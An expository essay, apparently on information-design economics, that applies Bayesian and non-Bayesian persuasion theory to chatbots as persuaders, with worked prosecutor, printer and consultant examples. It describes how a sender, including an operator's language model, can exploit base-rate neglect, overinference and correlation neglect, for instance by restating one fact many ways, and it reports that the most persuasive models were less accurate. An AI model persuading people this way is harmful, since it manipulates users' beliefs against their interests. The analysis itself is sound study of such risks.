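# Language models as persuaders of people who do not update beliefs by Bayes' rule

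## What does persuasion theory predict for a receiver who follows Bayes' rule?

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone else believes or does. Economists study it as a game between a sender, who has information or arguments and wants a certain decision, and a receiver, who hears the sender and then decides. Much of the theory assumes that the receiver follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for correctly updating a belief after new evidence. People often depart from that rule in systematic ways, as *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) points out.

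Language models are a new kind of sender in persuasion theory. A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by repeating this prediction. A chatbot is a language model that holds conversations. A campaign, charity or firm can use a chatbot to argue its case to thousands of people at once, with any emphasis, length or wording, and using true or false claims. To measure how much such a sender gains from people's errors, we need to know how much it could gain from people who make none.

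### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can often change the decision of a receiver who updates correctly and knows that the sender chose the information to influence her. The example they used is now standard in the field.

A prosecutor (the sender) wants a judge (the receiver) to convict a defendant. The state of the world is either "guilty" or "innocent", and neither the prosecutor nor the judge observes it. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and is assumed to convict. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

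The prosecutor's only tool is the design of the investigation: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness. In the model an investigation is a signaling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The prosecutor fixes the scheme before any result comes in, the judge knows the scheme, and the law obliges the prosecutor to report the result honestly. Economists call this commitment. When a message m arrives, the judge turns her prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

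P(guilty | m) = 0.3 × P(m | guilty) / [0.3 × P(m | guilty) + 0.7 × P(m | innocent)]

If the investigation uncovers nothing, the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If it uncovers everything, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation between these two, which returns the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. Out of 100 defendants, "guilty" comes back for the 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so a judge who hears it faces even odds and convicts. She convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty, and she understands why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

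The judge has made no mistake. Her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100 (30 guilty people convicted, 40 innocent people acquitted), the same as if she ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. The investigation produces real information, but the prosecutor gets all of its value. He cannot get more convictions by changing the scheme. If it returned "guilty" for more than 3/7 of the innocent, the judge's posterior probability of guilt after a "guilty" result would fall below 0.5, and he would lose every conviction. If it returned "innocent" for some of the guilty, he would lose those convictions and gain nothing in return.

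### Why the limit is 60%

In the example, the receiver's posterior is 0.5 with probability 60% and 0 with probability 40%. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior. Bayes plausibility is the requirement that a Bayesian receiver's posteriors, averaged over all messages, equal her prior. Little (2023) gives the intuition in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*. If the receiver expected to hold a higher belief on average after hearing the sender, she should already have raised her belief.

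Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction that correct updating places on a sender with commitment. For any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signaling scheme produces it. The probability of a message in a given state equals the posterior for that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior for that state. The probability of the message "guilty" when the defendant is innocent is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

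Suppose the judge convicts in a share q of cases. Her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 in each of them, so those cases contribute at least q/2 to her average belief. That average must be 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6. Extra messages, a longer investigation or a different order of witnesses do not change this limit.

In more complicated problems, economists find the limit with a construction called concavification. They graph the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's belief, then find the smallest concave function that lies on or above the graph. For the prosecutor, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. The concave function rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, the best conviction rate. The sender can reach any point on the sloping part because it is a weighted average of the line's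 two ends. The beliefs at the ends are the receiver's possible posteriors, and the weights are the probabilities of the messages that produce them, which Bayes plausibility fixes.

The construction also shows when a sender has nothing to gain. If the payoff curve is concave, the string lies on the curve and the sender does best to reveal nothing. If the curve is convex, full disclosure is best. In a case Little works through, the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief, so the curve is a straight line and every scheme gives the same expected payoff. A campaign that only wants voters to think a little better of its candidate therefore gains nothing, on average, from a Bayesian audience, but one that has to get voters past a threshold can gain a lot.

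### What the result assumes

The theory's predictions depend mainly on four assumptions: the receiver knows the signaling scheme, the sender cannot depart from it, the receiver updates correctly, and wording has no effect of its own. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) observe in *Information Design with Large Language Models* that in the classical models only the correlation between states and messages changes beliefs. Two messages that are as likely as each other in every state must therefore have the same effect, however differently they read, and an advertising slogan that a firm prints on good and bad products alike should have no effect. Little stresses that the sender also needs a fairly good idea of the receiver's prior and threshold for action.

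The commitment assumption has drawn the most criticism. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where something outside the conversation enforces commitment. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. Drug companies must register a trial's design before they enroll patients. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and stick to it. Little accepts such examples but doubts that full commitment holds in most conversations between people, and finds it implausible in election campaigns, where the pressure to exaggerate is high.

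Commitment also combines three assumptions, which Arieli and Stewart (2025) separate in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*: the sender gathers information publicly, discloses all the results, and cannot invent or misreport a result (verifiability). They drop the first two and keep verifiability. In their model, the sender runs experiments privately and shows the receiver only the results that suit him, and she does not know how many he ran. The sender can still reach the full-commitment payoff if at least one experiment is always possible and the receiver has some justifiable response that the sender likes no better than the actions in the full-commitment solution.

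In one of their examples, a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and adopts it only if she comes to believe the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. With commitment, the seller can get her to adopt it two times out of three. In the version without commitment, the seller can run one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time, and so on, and shows one favorable result whenever there is one. The buyer knows the seller may be hiding unfavorable results, so the seller has to use more demanding tests than under commitment. A favorable result that would justify a belief of 5/6 on its own now raises her belief only to 3/4, and she still adopts two times out of three. A receiver who discounts properly for hidden evidence is no worse protected than one who sees everything, as long as nobody can fake the evidence.

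### A sender whose word is free

A sender can lose the ability to persuade when the receiver cannot verify what it says. In a cheap-talk game (Crawford and Sobel, 1982, *Strategic Information Transmission*), an informed sender can say anything without penalty, and its messages carry more information the closer its interests are to the receiver's. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) shows that under cheap talk he never gets one. If some statement led the judge to convict, he would make it in every case, so it would carry no information and she would ignore it. A sender can do better when there is more to communicate than a single yes or no. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) finds that a sender whose motive does not depend on the truth can gain credibility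 by degrading the information that serves its interests.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an intermediate case, in which an institution issues its official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the sender likes. If the official report is issued at least 4/7 of the time, the prosecutor can make it more honest to offset his own interference and keep his 60% conviction rate. Below 4/7, his interference alone labels more than 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty, and the judge stops convicting altogether.

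### The Bayesian benchmark

The Bayesian benchmark is the best expected payoff that a sender can get from a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule and knows the signaling scheme. In the example it is a 60% conviction rate, and in general it is the value of the concave function at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other communication game between the same two parties gives the sender more, so the benchmark is a useful upper limit even when the sender cannot commit to a scheme.

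A sender does better than the Bayesian benchmark when the receiver's actual decisions give the sender a higher expected payoff than this ceiling. A prosecutor who won convictions in 75% of such cases would have exceeded it, because no design of the evidence can produce that rate with a Bayesian judge who knows the design. De Clippel and Zhang describe the two extremes. The worst receiver for the sender is a stubborn one who never changes her belief, and the best is a gullible one who adopts whatever belief the sender suggests, so a gullible judge would convict everyone.

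A sender can beat this benchmark even when the receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, if the receiver is wrong about the scheme that generates the messages. A judge who believes that the investigation always reveals the truth will convict on every "guilty" message, and a prosecutor who knows this can design an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 100 defendants. A receiver whose prior differs from the sender's can also be easier to move than the benchmark allows. Conversely, a sender who falls short of the benchmark may still be benefiting from the receiver's errors. If a prosecutor with no commitment talks his way to a 40% conviction rate, he is below the 60% ceiling, but a Bayesian judge who understood his motives would have convicted no one.

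### How a chatbot differs from the prosecutor

One way to shape what a chatbot writes when it argues for something is prompting, which means giving the model written instructions that the person it is talking to usually does not see. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such instructions. One was a bare request to be as persuasive as possible, while others called for storytelling or for facts and evidence.

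Post-training changes the model itself through further training after the initial round. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment. They also trained a model to predict belief change and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarding a model whenever its message moved a simulated receiver's decision in the right direction.

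In one respect, a chatbot is more like the prosecutor than a human talker is. With fixed settings and a fixed prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible message in every situation, which is why Cheng and You model it as a signaling scheme. But the receiver does not know this scheme. Even in their training set-up, the simulated receiver (a second language model) gets the message, the prior and the payoffs but not the scheme, and they concede that realistic persuasion may depart from the canonical assumptions. A person who chats with a model on a website knows even less. The operator can rewrite the prompt overnight, and the user cannot tell whether the model would have argued the opposite case just as fluently.

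Nothing guarantees that the evidence is real, either. Hackenburg and colleagues had 466,769 of their models' claims checked for accuracy, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So verifiability, the one element of commitment that Arieli and Stewart still needed, holds only as far as users check what they read. But it would be too pessimistic to call a chatbot's arguments pure cheap talk because, as Little notes, much persuasive speech offers reasons, and a listener can judge a reason without trusting the person who gives it. A chatbot's arguments probably fall somewhere between the prosecutor's certified report and his bare word, and where they fall will vary with the topic and with how much the user already knows.

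### How experiments measure persuasion

Experiments do not measure priors and signaling schemes directly. In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate it again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used ten British policy positions and randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control group that chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. The control group matters because people may change their answer simply because they are asked twice or have just had a pleasant chat. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between the persuaded group and the control group, in percentage points (pp). When the persuaders were ordinary members of the public, the effect was 4.7 pp.

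Researchers also measure the share of people who end up on one side or take an action such as donating. In the same study, 48% of participants who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. This measure is closer to the prosecutor's problem because it depends on how many people cross a threshold.

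An average on a 0 to 100 scale corresponds to the straight-line payoff, for which the theory predicts no gain from a Bayesian audience. However, a positive average shift does not prove that people update badly. Bayes plausibility averages over every state the receiver thought possible, whereas an experiment on a single policy question covers only one of them, and the facts may favor the assigned position more than participants had supposed.

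## Which departures from Bayes' rule help a sender, and which hurt?

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate assumes a judge who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that she makes the same kind of mistake every time she turns a result into a belief, though she still knows the signaling scheme and he still cannot depart from it. Depending on the mistake, his best conviction rate rises to 76%, falls to 43%, or stays at exactly 60%. This example supports de Clippel and Zhang, who call it naive to expect any such mistake to work in the sender's favor.

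### Distortion functions

De Clippel and Zhang's main tool is a distortion function D, which turns the correct Bayesian posterior ν into the belief D(ν) that a biased receiver holds. The function can depend on her prior, but not on the investigation that led to ν.

A receiver has a distortion function if and only if her belief after a message depends only on her prior and the relative probabilities of that message in the different states. Suppose one test comes back positive for all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones, and another for 70% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent. On either test, a positive result is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, so a judge who has a distortion function must move from the same prior to the same belief after either result. Her belief must not depend on the result's name or on what other results the test could have returned.

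Many biases meet this condition, including updating too little or too much, shifting beliefs toward what one wants to be true, and giving small probabilities too much weight in decisions. A receiver who applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from a different prior than the sender also meets it. The condition fails for someone who stops paying attention when a report has too many possible outcomes, or someone who sometimes misreads unwelcome evidence as welcome. It also fails for correlation neglect, which means treating messages that share a source as independent evidence, and for any reaction to wording, because two labels for the same result would then produce two beliefs.

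Concavification still gives the sender's best payoff for receivers inside the class. The sender controls only the evidence, and the correct posteriors average to the prior even if the receiver does not hold them. The construction is therefore the same as before, except that the height of the graph at each correct posterior ν is now the sender's payoff from the action the receiver takes when she believes D(ν).

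In the prosecutor's case, the new graph is still a single step from 0 to 1, but the step may no longer be at 0.5. It is at c, the correct posterior at which the judge's distorted belief reaches 0.5. As long as c lies between the prior and 1, the best conviction rate is 0.3/c. The judge's mistake helps the prosecutor if it puts c below 0.5 and hurts him if it puts c above 0.5.

Some biased receivers change their beliefs after a message that contains no information. For example, a judge who gives her prior too little weight moves her belief from 0.3 toward 0.5 after any result, even one that is equally likely for guilty and innocent defendants. The sender therefore has to compare his best scheme with staying silent, whereas for a Bayesian receiver silence has the same effect as an uninformative message.

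### The prosecutor and the biased judge

The most common model of biased updating comes from the economist David Grether, who proposed it in 1980. Grether's rule puts an exponent alpha on the prior and an exponent beta on the probabilities of the message:

P(guilty | m) = 0.3^alpha × P(m | guilty)^beta / [0.3^alpha × P(m | guilty)^beta + 0.7^alpha × P(m | innocent)^beta]

When the exponents alpha and beta are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. An alpha below 1 is base-rate neglect: the judge underweights the fact that only 30% of defendants are guilty. A beta below 1 is underinference, where the judge reacts too weakly to the evidence, and a beta above 1 is overinference, where the judge reacts too strongly. For each state, the matching distortion function multiplies ν^beta by the prior to the power alpha − beta, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

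The algebra is easier in odds. The prosecutor should still return "guilty" for every guilty defendant, since this makes the message both more frequent and more convincing. Let x be the share of innocent defendants who get the same result. The message is then 1/x times as likely for the guilty, and the judge convicts if her odds of guilt are at least 1:

(3/7)^alpha × (1/x)^beta ≥ 1, which gives x ≤ (3/7)^(alpha/beta)

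best conviction rate = 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^(alpha/beta)

With alpha at 0.5 and beta at 1, x is the square root of 3/7, or about 0.65. The prosecutor can get 46 of the 70 innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, for a conviction rate of 76%. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0.5, x is the square of 3/7, or about 0.18. He can get only 13 innocent defendants convicted, and the conviction rate falls to 43%.

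When both exponents are 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the rate returns to 60%. This judge reacts too little to everything, so all her beliefs are closer to 0.5 than they should be. Each one is still on the correct side of 0.5, so she makes the same decisions as a Bayesian. But this depends on the threshold for conviction. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.75, a prosecutor could get 33% of defendants convicted, compared with 40% under a Bayesian judge with the same threshold.

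The conservative receiver makes a different kind of mistake. She works out the correct posterior and then moves only part of the way toward it, so that her belief is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior, with weight lambda on the posterior. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use this model for people who discount what an algorithm tells them, for example a merchant who gets a fraud warning from an online marketplace. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, applies it to the prosecutor. The judge convicts if

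(1 − lambda) × 0.3 + lambda × ν ≥ 0.5, which gives ν ≥ 0.3 + 0.2/lambda

best conviction rate = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2/lambda)

At a lambda of 0.7, the correct posterior has to reach about 0.59 for the judge to convict, and the conviction rate is 51%. As lambda falls, the prosecutor needs stronger evidence. At 2/7 he needs proof, because 0.3 + 0.2/(2/7) equals 1, and he gets only the 30 guilty defendants convicted. Below 2/7, the judge acquits everyone because even proof is not enough. The same formula applies to a judge who overshoots. At a lambda of 1.5, the posterior needs to reach only 0.43, and the conviction rate is 69%.

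| Judge | Correct posterior needed to convict | Innocent defendants who get a "guilty" result | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Base-rate neglect (alpha 0.5, beta 1) | 0.40 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Underinference (alpha 1, beta 0.5) | 0.70 | 18% | 43% | 87% |
| Both (alpha 0.5, beta 0.5) | 0.50 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Conservative (lambda 0.7) | 0.59 | 30% | 51% | 79% |
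| Very conservative (lambda below 2/7) | none is enough | – | 0% | 70% |
| Overreacting (lambda 1.5) | 0.43 | 56% | 69% | 61% |

Underinference and conservatism both describe people who react too little to evidence, and the two are hard to tell apart when the evidence is moderate. A beta of 0.5 and a lambda of 0.5 give the same conviction rate here. The two differ when the evidence is conclusive. If a result never occurs for an innocent defendant, a judge who follows Grether's rule becomes certain of guilt however small her beta is, so the prosecutor can always get the guilty convicted. A conservative judge never becomes certain, and with a lambda of 0.2 her belief in guilt cannot rise above 0.44.

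These figures also hold only if the prosecutor knows about the mistake and designs the investigation around it. If he doesn't, he loses much more when the judge underinfers than when she neglects base rates. The best scheme for a Bayesian judge brings her belief to exactly 0.5, with no margin. If he uses that scheme on a judge with base-rate neglect, he still gets his 60% and misses only the other 16 points, but if the judge underinfers even slightly, her belief stays just below 0.5 and he gets no convictions.

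De Clippel and Zhang show that a cautious sender can guard against errors in the judge's belief by aiming a little above the threshold. If the belief might be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the sender should aim for a Bayesian posterior of 0.55, which guarantees a conviction rate of about 55%.

### Why biased receivers cannot be ranked in general

Base-rate neglect does not always help a sender, and conservatism does not always hurt one, though the table might suggest otherwise. De Clippel and Zhang prove this for updating rules whose distortion functions are one-to-one, meaning that no two correct posteriors lead to the same distorted belief. For any two different rules of this kind, the sender does better with a receiver who uses the first rule in some persuasion problems and with a receiver who uses the second in others. Bayes' rule is itself one of these rules, because its distortion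 function leaves every posterior unchanged, so a Bayesian receiver is neither always easier nor always harder to persuade than a biased one.

The proof constructs a problem in which the sender gains from a receiver who follows one rule but gains nothing from a receiver who follows the other. If the two rules differ, some distorted belief b corresponds to a different correct posterior under each. Suppose the receiver has a set of actions from which she chooses the one the sender wants only when she believes exactly b. Suppose also that this action gives the sender a positive payoff in one state and a negative payoff in the others. The size of the loss can be set so that the sender's average payoff from the action is positive at the correct posterior that produces b under one rule, but not at the correct posterior that produces b under the other. Changing the payoffs reverses which receiver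 the sender gains from.

In one of their less contrived examples, a manager can launch a new venture and put either Abe or Bob in charge. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad, and Abe gathers information about it. If the manager picks him, Abe gains 1 when the venture is good and loses 2 when it is bad. But she prefers Bob once she is more than 80% sure that the venture is good. Abe would like to tell her the truth, but if his good news is too convincing, she will pick Bob. With a Bayesian manager, his best scheme leaves her exactly 80% sure with probability 5/8 and otherwise shows her that the venture is bad, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.25. If she is slightly conservative, with a lambda of 0.9, he can give her evidence that would make a Bayesian 5/6 sure, and she will be only 80% sure. This lets him be more accurate, so he recommends fewer bad ventures and his expected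 payoff rises to 0.30.

This depends on Abe caring about the state of the world as well as the manager's decision. When the sender cares only about the decision, as the prosecutor does, he always does better with a less conservative receiver, meaning one with a higher lambda. This is because he can produce any pattern of beliefs in a less conservative receiver that he can produce in a more conservative one, using weaker evidence.

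Base-rate neglect has no such ranking even for senders of this kind, because it helps a sender who argues against the prior and hurts one who relies on it. Suppose a defense lawyer wants the same judge to dismiss the case before trial, which she will do only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at most 0.2. The lawyer can get 87.5% of cases dismissed if the judge is Bayesian, but only 81% if her alpha is 0.5, because she then gives too little weight to the fact that most defendants are innocent, which is the strongest point in his clients' favor.

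The stubborn receiver is still the worst for the sender and the gullible receiver is still the best, but neither contradicts the theorem. The stubborn receiver's distortion function maps every posterior to the same belief, so it is not one-to-one. The gullible receiver has no distortion function, because she responds to what the message claims and ignores how likely the sender was to send it in each state.

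### Reasons and recommendations

With a Bayesian receiver, a sender loses nothing by replacing all his messages with bare recommendations. This is a version of the revelation principle from economics. Suppose two messages both lead the receiver to buy a product. If the sender merges them into the single message "buy", the correct posterior after the merged message is a weighted average of the two original posteriors. Buying was the best choice at both, so it is also the best choice at their average.

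With a biased receiver, the last step can fail, because distorting the average of two beliefs is not the same as averaging the two distorted beliefs. De Clippel and Zhang show that the argument still holds if the distortion function turns straight lines into straight lines. Conservative updating does this, as does Grether's rule when beta is 1, so base-rate neglect alone does not break the argument. With three or more states and any other beta, the revelation principle fails in at least one problem. With two states, as in the prosecutor's case, the principle holds as long as stronger evidence always leads to a stronger belief.

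Suppose a shop sells a printer that is equally likely to be ideal for the home, ideal for the office, or defective, and a customer buys it only if she thinks the chance of a defect is at most 1/4. The seller says "perfect for the home" or "perfect for the office" whenever that is true. When the printer is defective, he uses each message half the time. A Bayesian customer learns from either message which use the printer might suit, but she still puts the chance of a defect at 1/3, so she doesn't buy it.

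If the customer overinfers, with a beta of 2, she squares the probability of the message in each state. "Perfect for the home" has probability 1 if the printer is ideal for the home and 1/2 if it is defective, so she puts the chance of a defect at 0.25/1.25, or 20%, and buys. She also buys after the other message, so the seller makes a sale every time. If he had merged the two messages into "buy", he would have said the same thing in every state, and her estimate of the chance of a defect would have stayed at 1/3.

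The seller could still do reasonably well with recommendations alone by sometimes advising her not to buy a defective printer. The best such scheme lets him sell to her 94% of the time, compared with 100% if he gives reasons. With a Bayesian customer, he can sell at most 89% of the time, with or without reasons. So about half of what he gains from her mistake depends on giving her a specific reason.

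If the customer underinfers, splitting the "buy" message hurts the seller instead. At a beta of 0.5, the best scheme with a plain "buy" sells 81% of the time, while the best scheme that splits it evenly into home and office messages sells only 74%. A chatbot that explains its advice can therefore exploit some people more than one that only recommends, but it has less success with others. De Clippel and Zhang also show that for any receiver with a distortion function, whenever a best scheme exists, the sender can reach the same payoff with no more messages than there are states, so dividing the messages further doesn't help.

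### When a bias protects the receiver

The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts, which is what the judge cares about. In every scheme that gets all the guilty convicted, each further conviction is of an innocent person, so it helps the prosecutor and hurts the judge. A Bayesian judge gets 70% of verdicts right, whether or not she sees the evidence. A judge who neglects base rates gets 54% right. A judge who underinfers gets 87% right, because she is harder to convince and the prosecutor has to run a more informative investigation.

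The judge's mistake helps her only because the prosecutor adapts to it. If the investigation were fixed, the mistake could not improve her verdicts. If the prosecutor wanted only correct verdicts and disclosed everything, a Bayesian judge would get all of them right, while a judge with a lambda of 0.2 would still acquit everyone and get 70% right. De Clippel and Zhang mention a doctor who wants the best for a patient who updates too little on bad news. Because the doctor isn't trying to manipulate her, the patient's conservatism doesn't protect her, and it may lead her to forgo an operation she needs.

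They work out the effect on welfare for a firm that sells to a single customer. The product's value to her lies between 0 and 1, and she buys if she expects it to exceed her outside option, which is what she would get by not buying. Her beliefs lean toward a fixed opinion of the product. The firm does best by telling her only whether the value is above a cutoff, which it sets as low as it can while still getting her to buy. If all values are equally likely and the outside option is worth 0.6, the firm sets the cutoff at 0.2 for a Bayesian customer. She buys 80% of the time and gets 0.6 on average, the same as if she never bought.

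A conservative customer with a lambda of 0.7 shifts her estimate toward the average value of 0.5, which is below her outside option, so the firm has to raise the cutoff to about 0.29. Her average payoff rises to 0.63. At a lambda of 1/3, the cutoff reaches 0.6. She buys exactly when she should and gets 0.68, the most that any information could give her. If she is even more conservative, she misses some good products, and below a lambda of 0.2 the firm cannot sell to her at all.

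A customer who is biased in favor of the product does worse. Suppose she puts a weight of 0.2 on a fixed belief that the product is worth 0.8. The cutoff drops to 0.1, and she ends up with 0.555 on average, so she would have been better off staying out of the shop. If the weight is 1/3 or more, the firm can sell to her every time without telling her anything.

Pan and colleagues state that in this model persuasion never leaves a conservative receiver worse off than she would be with no persuasion. Before she hears anything, her default action is at least as good, by her own prior, as any alternative. She switches only if another action looks at least as good as the default under her updated belief, which is a mixture of her prior and the correct posterior. Since the new action does not look better under the prior, it must look at least as good under the correct posterior, which is what a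 Bayesian with the same evidence would believe. This argument fails when lambda is above 1, and no similar guarantee holds for base-rate neglect, as the judge with 54% correct verdicts shows.

Mistaken beliefs about how qualities are related can protect people in a similar way. Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, describe a company that cares only whether a project is profitable and hires a consultant who cares only whether it is sustainable. The two qualities tend to go together, but the company treats them as independent. It therefore underestimates the chance that a sustainable project is also profitable, and treats a recommendation to continue as weaker evidence of profitability than it is. To stay persuasive, the consultant has to tie her advice more closely to profitability. She recommends continuing with profitable but unsustainable projects 93% of the time,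 whereas 50% would have been enough for a company with correct beliefs.

The company's chance of making the right decision rises from 60% to 64.3%, and the consultant's chance of getting what she wants falls from 95% to 90.7%. Senkov and Kerman show that in their model the mistake helps the receiver if and only if it makes him underestimate the chance that he and the sender want the same thing. With different starting probabilities, the same bias can leave him worse off.

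### How large the errors are

Whether real people are easier or harder to persuade than the Bayesian judge depends on the sizes of these errors. In the usual experiment, a participant knows that a bag is equally likely to hold mostly red or mostly blue balls, sees one ball drawn from it, and says how likely each type of bag is. The experimenter knows the correct answer, so the error is easy to measure. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 survey of this research concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias."

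Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out a gap in the evidence for underinference. Benjamin's appendix lists more than 500 experimental treatments with symmetric signals, from 21 papers, and the signal was correct at least 60% of the time in all of them. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler ran an experiment with 500 people and 16 signal strengths, including very weak ones. When the signal was correct at least two times out of three, participants underinferred, as in the earlier studies. When it was correct less than 60% of the time, they overinferred, and they treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong. The switch from overinference to underinference came at an accuracy of about 64%.

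The results fit a simple formula in which people act as if a signal's strength were 0.88 times its true strength to the power 0.76. Strength here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is in one state than in the other. Augenblick and colleagues attribute this pattern to imprecision, meaning that people are unsure how much a piece of evidence should count and so treat its strength as closer to average than it is. Participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, and those with more practice at the task made smaller ones.

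The pattern also appears where more money is at stake. In a sports-betting market with more than 20,000 events, and in the prices of options on the US stock market, the implied probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and news carried little information, and too little near the end, when news carried a lot. These prices reflect the market as a whole, so they are weaker evidence of any one person's beliefs.

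The prosecutor's "guilty" message has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, the same as a signal that is correct 70% of the time. This is just on the underinference side of the switch. According to the formula, people would treat the message as about 92% as strong as it is (a beta of 0.92 in Grether's rule). Under the scheme designed for a Bayesian, a judge who made an error of this typical size would put the probability of guilt at 48% after a "guilty" message, so she would acquit everyone. A prosecutor who knew about the error could adjust the scheme and get 57% of defendants convicted, compared with 60% if the judge were Bayesian.

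Whether this error helps or hurts the sender depends on the prior, because the prior determines how strong the evidence has to be. If only 10% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor needs strong evidence, people underinfer from it, and his highest achievable conviction rate falls from 20% to 13%. If 45% are guilty, weak evidence is enough, people overinfer from it, and the rate rises from 90% to 93%. The error has no effect on the rate at a prior of about 36%. It therefore helps a sender when people are already close to being persuaded and hurts when they are far from it.

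These results don't include base-rate neglect, because the participants in this experiment started from even odds. Psychologists have documented base-rate neglect since the 1970s, and de Clippel and Zhang cite several studies of judges that find mistakes in statistical reasoning, including base-rate neglect. A small amount of it would turn the prosecutor's loss into a gain. With the measured error in reading evidence, his best conviction rate equals the Bayesian benchmark when alpha is about 0.92, and it would be 64% at an alpha of 0.8.

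How people misread evidence also depends on the setting. In the experiments in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2023), people tended to overreact when the problem was complex or the information noisy, and to underreact when the problem was simple and the information precise. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* attributes both errors to limited attention, which leads people to start from what similar problems have taught them and adjust only partly for the features of the current one. Someone reading a chatbot's argument about tax policy has to guess how reliable it is, while a laboratory participant is told how often the signal is right. A political question is also closer to the complex and noisy settings in which Ba and colleagues found overreaction.

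## What can a sender gain from repetition, order and wording?

In the examples so far, the prosecutor sent a single message and could not influence the errors the judge made. A sender who can repeat himself, spread evidence over time or choose his words may get even a judge who interprets each individual report correctly to convict 94 defendants out of 100.

### One report, many copies

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver whose only mistake is correlation neglect. She knows how reliable each message is and updates correctly from a single message. When she gets several, she multiplies their probabilities together, as if each came from a separate investigation.

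Suppose the prosecutor orders one forensic test and has K experts report its result. The judge thinks there were K tests. If the test returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and a share x of innocent ones, her odds of guilt after K "guilty" reports are (3/7) × (1/x)^K. This is Grether's rule with an alpha of 1 and a beta of K, so K copies of a report work exactly like overinference from one. She convicts if x is at most (3/7)^(1/K), which gives

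best conviction rate with K copies = 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^(1/K)

| Copies | Innocent defendants who get a "guilty" result | Correct probability of guilt after that result | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 40% | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 75% | 36% | 83% | 47% |
| 10 | 92% | 32% | 94% | 36% |

With ten copies, the test provides almost no information, since a "guilty" result should raise the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt only from 30% to 32%. She convicts because she treats each copy as new evidence and so updates on the same result ten times.

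In the earlier examples beta was a trait of the judge, but here the prosecutor sets it by choosing K. He can also repeat results to offset underinference. A judge with a beta of 0.5 convicts at most 43% of defendants if she hears each result once, but 60% if she hears it twice and treats the two reports as independent.

Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case because their receiver notices no correlation at all. A judge who treats ten copies of a report as three independent reports would convict at most 83% of defendants. The prosecutor also has to know how many of the copies she counts as independent. If he designs the test for a judge who counts all ten and she counts only three, her belief in guilt reaches only 36% and she acquits everyone.

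There is good evidence that people treat related pieces of information as if they were independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Levy and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019), among others, and work by Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015) that connects correlation neglect to political views. A language model can easily restate one fact in ten ways. Models persuade more when they supply more information, but this may not be due to correlation neglect, because a reply with ten facts may contain ten separate pieces of evidence, and then a reader is right to count them all.

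### How close a sender can come to full control

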